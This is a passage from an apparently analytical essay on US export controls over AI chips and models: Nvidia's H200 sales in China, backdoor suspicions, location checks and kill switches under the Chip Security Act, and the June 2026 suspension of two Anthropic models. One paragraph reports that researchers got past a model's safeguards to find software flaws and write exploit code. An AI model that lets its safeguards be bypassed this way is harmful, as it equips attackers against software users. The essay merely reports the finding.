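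Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). That month The Information reported that officials had offered companies a compromise. They could apply to buy a limited number of H200s for training new AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Many were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

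By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

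Kress also said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s there in the quarter ending 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server had cost very roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 60,000 chips, so most of the stock in Hong Kong must belong to another quarter's sales or not yet count as sold. Either way, Beijing was holding back far more H200s than it had let in.

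### Why Nvidia's share can be 34 percent or zero

The market researcher IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That was 44 percent fewer than a year earlier and gave Nvidia 34 percent of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000. Alibaba's chip division had 7 percent of the market, and the Chinese firms Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon had 3 to 5 percent each.

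In June 2026, the last month of IDC's count, Brookings wrote that American chip companies had "exactly zero market share" in China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said much the same in October 2025. The equity research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025 and expected it to fall to about 8 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

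| Estimate | Period | Nvidia's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the export controls | about 95% | Nvidia's own figure for its market in China |
| Huang | October 2025 | 0% | New sales of its advanced data-centre chips |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | AI chips, whole year |
| Brookings | June 2026 | 0% | In practice, the advanced chips that Beijing was refusing |
| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | AI chips, whole year |
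| IDC | January to June 2026 | 34% | Number of data-centre accelerators shipped |

Brookings applied the figure of zero to the whole Chinese market, which was wrong. The figure was roughly right for the most advanced chips that Washington would license, because Chinese companies received no H200s through official channels until August. IDC's 678,000 chips therefore cannot have been licensed H200s. They were presumably weaker products that American rules still allowed, perhaps with some older stock.

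IDC's figures imply that Chinese customers bought about 2 million AI chips in half a year. If the market had continued at that pace and Nvidia had sold nothing more in 2026, the 678,000 chips it had already sold would still have made up about 17 percent of the year's total, more than Bernstein forecast. Bernstein may have been forecasting revenue, in which cheap chips count for less, or it may have been too pessimistic about Nvidia.

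Counting units also gives a modest graphics card the same weight as a top training chip. Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's latest Ascend chips were roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, while AsiaOne reported that the H200 had capabilities no Chinese chip could yet match. Both may be true, since Nvidia's advantage lies partly in its software.

All these figures cover new sales, but a backdoor would be in the chips China already owns. A 44 percent fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators to China in the first half of 2025, and most are presumably still running. Beijing's refusal to import more does not remove any backdoor they contain.

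### The argument over buying H200s

Wang and Delach examined what official Chinese media and commentators close to policymakers wrote about the H200. The case for buying it was that China had plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, so its companies trained models more slowly than American companies did and could serve fewer users. *People's Daily* admitted in July 2025 that the Nvidia chip then on offer could not meet the needs of the largest models. *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper, said companies still preferred Nvidia's stronger chips for training.

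Opponents worried most about depending on Washington again. The H20 had gone from legal to illegal overnight, and *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust. Opponents also feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those firms needed large orders and feedback from users. Some objected to CUDA, the Nvidia software in which most AI developers write their programs, because the more Chinese code depended on it, the more expensive it would be to move to Huawei's equivalent.

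Concerns about surveillance, tracking and remote shutdown were another reason not to buy. Wang and Delach think the accusation against the H20 also damaged the H200's reputation and was enough to keep Nvidia's chips out of critical infrastructure and military modelling. They offer little evidence for the second claim, and Brookings mentions reports that institutions linked to the Chinese military were still trying to obtain Nvidia chips. Both could be true if those institutions wanted the chips for less sensitive work, but nobody outside them knows whether they did.

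Brookings attributes Beijing's refusal to the wish to build a Chinese chip industry, the fear of another American reversal, the progress of domestic alternatives, and a belief that spreading adequate AI through the economy matters more than having the best model. This explanation does not rely on backdoors. Brookings was arguing against American export controls, and an explanation based on unreliable supply suits that argument. Chinese newspapers, meanwhile, print what the state wants people to read, and security is a convenient public reason for protecting an industry. Neither source directly shows what Chinese officials believed.

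Chinese officials' actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements, because each objection calls for a different policy. If officials feared only another export ban, they would have reason to import as many H200s as possible before it, since the chips would keep running afterwards. If they feared a kill switch, they would keep the chips out of essential services. If they wanted to protect Huawei, they would limit imports even if someone proved that no H200 had a backdoor.

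The proposed quota of domestic chips fits the last motive best. It would have brought Huawei more orders but done nothing about a backdoor in the H200s that a company bought alongside domestic chips. The offer of H200s for training only is harder to interpret. It would reserve inference, the larger and less demanding part of the market, for Chinese chips. But it would also limit the harm from a kill switch, because a company can usually resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy, while an interruption to inference stops services that people are using. It would not protect against spying, since a model in training is among the most valuable things a company has.

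### Companies that still want American chips

If Chinese companies believed that Nvidia's chips could be switched off from abroad, they would presumably pay less for them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not let China buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Prosecutors in several countries have brought smuggling cases, though nobody has a reliable count of the chips that got through.

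Companies also bought whatever they legally could. In October, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported orders for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to need no special American permission. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders. By December, total Chinese orders had passed 10 million, though Nvidia planned to make only 6 million of the cards over one to two years, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) on the South Korean site iNews24. ByteDance and others had found that they could train small models by linking large numbers of these desktop cards, though with higher electricity bills.

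For larger models, Chinese companies rented Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Renting gives the United States more power than selling because the customer owns no hardware and the data centre's operator can refuse the next job, much as SWIFT can refuse the next payment message. Washington used that power in November 2026, when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, announced a rule against remote access to advanced American chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for such chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, and it extends licensing to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

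Within about two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending on buying and renting Nvidia hardware, but the companies had not settled the amounts and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule (Faisal, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, 2026). These plans suggest that China's leading companies got much of their computing power from offshore chips, although Brookings had called the use of such chips marginal in June.

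Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's products is strong evidence that fear of a backdoor did not drive their decisions, but weaker evidence that the fear was unfounded or that the government did not share it. A company deciding what to buy has little reason to worry about a wartime shutdown, because its Chinese competitors would lose their Nvidia chips at the same time. The government would suffer the whole loss, so it has a reason to restrict purchases that companies consider sensible, much as a bank regulator may forbid loans that each bank would like to make.

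But if American access had been the government's main worry, it should have objected to offshore renting at least as strongly as to imports. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia uses American chips in someone else's building, where a foreign government could seize or copy the model without any backdoor. Yet Beijing tolerated offshore renting while it held up H200s at its border. Part of the explanation may be that chips abroad cannot interrupt a Chinese hospital or power company. Another part is probably that imported chips compete with Huawei's for space in Chinese data centres.

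### How much each cause explains

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and its import approvals as causes of Nvidia's falling market share in China. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much each cause contributed, and each one strengthened the others.

China's industrial policy for semiconductors predates the backdoor accusation. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and the next year its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for replacing foreign components. Beijing can also shut out a superior foreign product for years without a backdoor accusation. From the early 2000s it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while the Chinese network UnionPay grew. It lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012,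 approved Mastercard only in 2020, and in mid-2026 still had not licensed Visa. Brookings sees the same patience in Beijing's treatment of AI chips.

Suspicion may have contributed even to this policy. The 2014 fund came little more than a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and in February 2014 Xi Jinping had said that without cybersecurity there could be no national security. A general distrust of American technology therefore influenced Chinese policy long before the regulator mentioned the H20. Nobody can say how large the fund would have been without that distrust.

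Export bans then gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy domestic chips. Before 2018, they could treat these chips as a patriotic expense. After the bans on ZTE and Huawei, a domestic supplier also protected them against being cut off, and after October 2022 it was often the only legal source. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025, before the regulator summoned Nvidia, so the backdoor accusation cannot have caused those sales or the years of design and factory investment behind them.

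The purchases that Washington would have allowed but Beijing refused set a rough upper limit on the sales Nvidia has lost to fear of a backdoor since July 2025. They include the H20s that Nvidia could have sold after that month and the H200s that Beijing held up in 2026, but not Blackwell chips and others that US rules blocked. The limit is high, because the stock in Hong Kong alone was almost as large as Nvidia's total shipments to China in the first half of the year.

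The lower limit is close to zero, because each refusal can also be explained without a backdoor. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and that regulators had moved against the H20 partly for that reason. Even without the insult, they had reason to refuse the chip, since he had told them openly that the sales were meant to keep China dependent. The order to avoid the RTX Pro 6000D followed reports that officials considered Chinese chips a match for Nvidia's weaker ones. The accusation itself came only two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again, when Beijing could no longer blame the Americans for withholding the chip and needed an argument against buying it.

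The true figure is probably nearer the lower limit. In early 2026 Beijing was prepared to let three companies import 400,000 H200s, which would be surprising if it firmly believed Washington could disable them. It also let companies keep using the Nvidia chips they already had. The clearest sign that security mattered is the reported exclusion of foreign chips from state-funded data centres, but governments often make state-funded buyers support domestic industry too, so it is unclear how much of the exclusion was due to suspicion.

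The speed of decoupling depended more on chip-making capacity than on suspicion of Nvidia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's half-yearly chip shipments in China fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. If Huawei's half-yearly shipments kept rising by that amount each year and demand stayed constant, it would need at least two and a half years to replace Nvidia's remaining 678,000. Other Chinese firms would supply some of the replacements, but demand is rising quickly. In September 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company was limiting foreign sales because it could hardly meet demand at home. More suspicion might persuade investors to build more factories, but until those factories were running, it could only leave Chinese companies with less computing power.

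### What suspicion can do alone

A buyer with good alternatives can drop a supplier on suspicion alone. In August 2018 Australia excluded from its 5G mobile networks any supplier that a foreign government was likely to be able to direct outside the law, which ruled out Huawei and ZTE. It published no proof of a backdoor. Australian operators could still buy from Nokia and Ericsson at a somewhat higher price. The other two explanations for China's behaviour do not apply to Australia, because China had not threatened to cut off supplies and Australia had no major network manufacturer to protect. Fear of what the suppliers might do is therefore by far the best explanation for the ban.

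No comparable evidence exists for Nvidia in China. The accusation gave officials a public reason to discourage purchases, and it may have determined which buildings could use Nvidia's chips. It probably also made Chinese operators more careful about outside connections and updates, which would reduce the value of any real backdoor. But there is no sign that it made companies want Nvidia's chips less, and Chinese chip production had begun to increase before the accusation. China would very likely have reduced its dependence on Nvidia even without the accusation, though it might have allowed in more H20s and H200s in the meantime.

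Suspicion of backdoors did little further harm to American interests in China because open bans and industrial policy had already done most of the damage. The United States has more to lose with customers who still buy freely, such as governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Most of them have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect, and many had little experience of American chip bans before the November rule. Their alternatives are still poor while Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. But Australia's 2018 decision to bar Huawei from its 5G networks suggests that they might turn away from American chips after a credible accusation, once another supplier has chips to sell.

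## Location checks and remote locks that are announced in advance

A government can forestall accusations that its companies' chips contain a hidden control by announcing the control in advance. Buyers then know what they are accepting and can refuse it. Members of the US Congress have proposed such controls since 2025, mainly to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China.

### Reporting, licensing and disabling

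These proposals would give Washington very different powers, although critics often call all of them backdoors or kill switches. Location verification is a declared check on roughly where an exported chip is, and it need not include a way to stop the chip. A periodic licence is a digital permit that expires, after which the chip stops working until it receives a new one. A declared kill switch disables the chip whenever someone sends the command.

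*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another variant, which lawmakers call geofencing. The chip determines its location and limits its own operation if it is in a forbidden country. This resembles a licence that depends only on where the chip is.

The designs differ most when the owner disconnects the machines from outside networks. A chip with a location check keeps running, and the government learns only that it has stopped answering. A chip with a kill switch also keeps running, because the shutdown command cannot reach it. But a chip that needs periodic licence renewals stops when its licence runs out. This requirement makes an installed chip more like SWIFT, because the buyer depends on a service that someone else can refuse to continue.

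The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. If each licence lasts 90 days and a buyer's chips renew on evenly spread dates, half of them will still be running 45 days after renewals end. A one-day licence would be almost as abrupt as a kill switch, while a one-year licence would give the buyer time to negotiate or find other chips.

### How a chip can show where it is

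*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a location check in which a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so the server can confirm which chip replied. The study suggests that manufacturers could add the check through a firmware update, without changing the hardware.

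Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore could be used to confirm that a chip in Malaysia had not been moved to China. Even a radio signal, which travels about 50% faster, could not make the round trip from Singapore to China in 10 milliseconds.

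A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Several landmark servers can narrow down the area, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes network checks as insufficient on their own. They are weakest near the borders of countries under export controls. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 kilometres from China, a distance that adds only about 1.5 milliseconds to a round trip, which is less than ordinary traffic can add.

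The check also does not show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A chip in Malaysia could pass the check every hour while training a model for a company in Beijing, which is why the Commerce Department needed a separate rule on remote access in November 2026. If a chip stops responding, an investigator can infer that it is missing, broken or offline, but not where it has gone.

### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

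Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported AI chips. The department would also have had to study further controls, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then require any it considered appropriate. That wording is broad enough to include disabling the chips. China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' plans in its accusation against the H20 that July. It was right that they wanted tracking, and at least one bill would have required a study of remote interference.

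The bill became less strict as it advanced. By mid-July 2025, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed inspections and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. By the end of August, an amendment on the House website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had extended the deadline to one year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to a letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version of the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy.

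| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What each exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to check that nobody has illegally diverted it |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | The department may require them |
| Stronger controls later | Compulsory if the department considers them appropriate | Optional |
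| Changing how illegally acquired chips work | The department must study it | No mention |
| Waiver | None | Possible, on grounds that include American competitiveness |

The amendment lists several ways to comply. Inspectors could visit the data centre periodically, a company based in the United States could attest that it still controls all the chips, or the chips could respond to a landmark server. The department could also accept another method that gives significant confidence, and it could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. An exporter might therefore comply without any chip reporting its location, although the American Compass letter still describes the Act as requiring location verification technology.

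Inspections avoid the technical dispute, but an owner with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced.

The amendment neither requires disabling nor clearly forbids it. Nothing in it may be "construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not explicitly prohibit the department from requiring one, which would have been simple to do. The amendment also leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. A court might read the clause as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches, but a foreign buyer would be relying on that reading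 and on Congress not changing the law.

The Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's remained stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The same month, a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that the main package of Senate amendments would include the Act and two other bills on chip exports. White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the export-control measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

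Interest in the bills increased in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Two House committees were due to interview him on 1 December, and he was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month.

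Support in the Senate may not be enough for a measure to become law. The Senate's version of the previous year's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposed it. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were expected to leave it out of the final bill.

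### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

In March 2026 the SIA opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the Act, gave a different account in a November interview with *MIT Technology Review*. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, reports that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

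Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But other evidence suggests that tracking is possible. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published before the Act was introduced, reports that independent experts agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

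In December 2025, Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which is software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* reported that the software uses Nvidia's servers and would be available first for Blackwell chips.

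These examples show only that a chip can report its location when its owner wants it to, because Alphabet controls its own buildings and Nvidia's customers choose to install the fleet software. A smuggler's customer would want the check to fail, so the SIA's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible". Even an imperfect check could help, because an exporter would know which chips had stopped reporting and could ask the buyer to account for them.

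### Does a location check count as a backdoor?

A backdoor is hidden from the buyer, so a control that Congress debates in public is not a backdoor. Nvidia and other critics use the word more broadly to mean any access that the owner cannot refuse. In his August 2025 reply to the H20 accusation, Nvidia's David Reber distinguished optional software under the customer's control from permanent controls built into a chip. Fleet Intelligence is compatible with that position because the customer can choose not to use it, but a compulsory check is not compatible, even if it uses the same technology.

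Supporters correctly reply that a check that only measures delay cannot turn anything off, but the buyer also has to consider the update system that delivers it. If a manufacturer can add a location check by changing the firmware, a later update could add a licence or a kill switch. Supporters can fairly respond that buyers already take this risk when they accept Nvidia's updates. But the Act would change the buyer's reasons for trusting those updates, because Nvidia has a commercial motive not to interfere with its customers' chips and the Commerce Department, which would decide what the law required, does not.

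Foster's own plans weaken the supporters' case. Before the Act was introduced, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed time-limited licences enforced by the hardware. He now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Other supporters may oppose that bill, and the June amendment requires no such licence, but a foreign buyer can reasonably see tracking as a first step towards a remote lock.

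Critics also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could compromise the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. Nvidia and the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argue that built-in controls damage trust and security.

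The size of the security risk depends on the design. A location check adds software to a device that already receives software from its maker, so the extra risk is probably modest if competent engineers write the check. If chips need a licence to run, anyone who took over the licensing service could stop all of them, and so could a long technical failure.

The data a check collects may be more sensitive than the software. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. That record would help officials find smuggled chips, but it would also show foreign intelligence services where many countries keep their computing power. American agencies might use it for other purposes, as the US Treasury used SWIFT's business records to trace terrorist finance.

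Supporters also argue that location checks would make it safer for Washington to allow more exports. The 2025 bill mentioned "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries as a possible result, and the June amendment would have the Commerce Department recommend where the rules could become more flexible. The reasoning is sound, since an official who can detect diversion has less reason to refuse a sale. But neither text requires Washington to relax its export rules, and the department's November 2026 rule tightened them. A buyer who accepts tracking could still lose access to the next generation of chips.

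For governments worried about American power, a perfectly secure location check would be no better than a flawed one, because it would still give Washington a continuing say over machines in their territory. The option of company attestations would also favour American firms that operate data centres abroad. Supporters can answer that the United States already attaches conditions to export licences. That is a good answer for a single sale, but a weaker one for equipment a country may depend on for years, because the conditions could become stricter after it has paid.

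### When the loss of trust begins

The holder of a backdoor may not lose customers until somebody finds or suspects it. A declared control does not depend on secrecy, so its owner can use it repeatedly, but some buyers may start looking for alternatives as soon as they hear about it. They may react before the control exists, as China's regulator did in July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced. Sixteen months later the Act still had not become law, so it had given the United States no ability to track chips, though such proposals may already have harmed its companies' reputation.

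A location check can remain useful despite frequent use because an honest buyer loses nothing when a chip responds. An hourly check produces nearly 9,000 responses a year, and even when one exposes a smuggler, the method still works on everyone else's chips. Smugglers will look for ways around it, but they can start as soon as the government announces it. The announcement may also deter some of them, which a secret check could not do.

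A lock is harder to use repeatedly, since each refusal to renew a licence gives the buyer a new reason to leave. In the invented example used earlier, a single-use backdoor was worth 18.6. Suppose the government instead openly requires a periodically renewed licence, and each refusal to renew it carries an even chance that the rival will find a lasting replacement. Then *P* is still 0.95, but *S* is 0.5 instead of zero. The best threshold is again 16, and the licence is worth 8 / (0.145 + 0.405 × 1/3), or about 28.6.

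But the rival must first agree to buy chips that Washington can lock. If the chance of that is below about 65 percent (18.6 divided by 28.6), the declared licence is worth less than the backdoor, even if no other customers leave. China would be very unlikely to accept those terms, except for chips it could easily do without. A declared lock would therefore give Washington the most power over friendly or dependent countries, which it has the least reason to lock out.

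### Who would accept the controls?

American companies with data centres abroad would probably find the Act easiest to accept. They could attest that they still controlled their chips, and so might not need electronic tracking. Governments and companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf might accept location checks in return for faster licences, particularly if they did not plan to send chips elsewhere.

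Others would accept because they have no good alternative. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. These figures come from supporters of the bill, but Huawei was also struggling to meet demand within China in 2026. A country that disliked tracking would therefore have to keep buying American chips for now, and the lost sales might appear only years after it started funding an alternative.

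Under the waiver in the June amendment, the Commerce Department could suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips without such requirements. Washington could keep the controls while buyers had no other supplier and drop them once competitors arrived. But a buyer that had spent billions on another supplier might not return, so the waiver might come too late.

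There is little direct evidence that Chinese buyers distinguish tracking from disabling. Both the accusation against the H20 and the commentary that Wang and Delach studied treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same danger. Chinese companies seem less concerned, since they rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia even though the foreign operators knew where the machines were and could cut off access.

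Companies that tolerate such controls on chips they rent abroad may still reject them in their own data centres. When they rent, they risk losing a service but can keep their most important work in China. For a company that bought an H200 legally, a location check would only confirm that the chip was where Washington had allowed it to be. Owners of smuggled chips would have much more to lose, because an accurate location report could expose them, so they would have reason to keep those chips offline. Tracking could therefore leave legal sales to Chinese companies largely unharmed, if Beijing judged it separately from remote disabling.

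Beijing has reasons to treat every American control as a backdoor. Doing so helps it argue for Chinese chips, and it cannot be sure that Congress will stop at tracking. If Foster introduces his licence bill in 2027, Chinese officials will be able to cite it as evidence that a location check can lead to a remote lock, even if the bill has no chance of passing.

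## The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's strongest models abroad

In June 2026, while Congress was still debating what to require of exported chips, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two American AI models. It did so without a new law or a change to any chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew both models the same day. Allied governments and businesses lost access along with everyone else, so the episode is rare evidence of how friendly buyers react when the US government openly uses its control of an AI supplier.

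### What Washington ordered

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was on general sale and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Customers used both models over the internet and never held a copy of either.

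Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg did four days later. In the passage reprinted by News Times (2026), Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". That included foreigners working in the United States, some of them Anthropic staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

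Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get to use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that would contradict Anthropic's account.

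In 2019 Farrell and Newman observed that no American agency could order an internet company to stop serving a country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did something very similar, although its legal authority was doubtful. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific buyers, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because a user receives the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's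 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But doubts about the order did not protect foreign customers in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours, while a court would have needed weeks or months to rule on it.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still discussing with the government when its other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5 again. American defenders therefore regained the stronger model before allied ones did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return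 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its present and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often.

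An American company made all these concessions. Washington had demanded nothing from foreign governments, so the case cannot show whether cutting off a model makes another state give in. China lost little official access, since Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies. Most of the foreign customers who lost access were in friendly countries.

### What allied buyers said and did

Within days, Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The government-appointed French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the suspension as the long-feared "kill switch" made real. The term is loose here, because Anthropic had only stopped providing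 a service, and its customers' own computers kept working.

Changes in buyers' behavior are harder to find. Most of the steps commentators cited as signs of a European move away from American technology came before the order.

| Date | Step | Status or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | Germany, France and the Netherlands moved public-sector systems off Microsoft | Under way |
| Before June 2026 | The European Parliament replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant | Done |
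| April 2026 | Britain began a £500 million programme of investment in domestic AI firms | Funded |
| May 2026 | Thales and Telefónica signed cloud partnerships with Google | Towards an American supplier |
| 3 June 2026 | The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package | Proposed law, financing unsettled |
| After 12 June 2026 | Indian commentators called for a $5 billion annual AI fund | Proposal |
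| After 12 June 2026 | A German member of the European Parliament called for a shared pool of computing power with other middle powers | Proposal |

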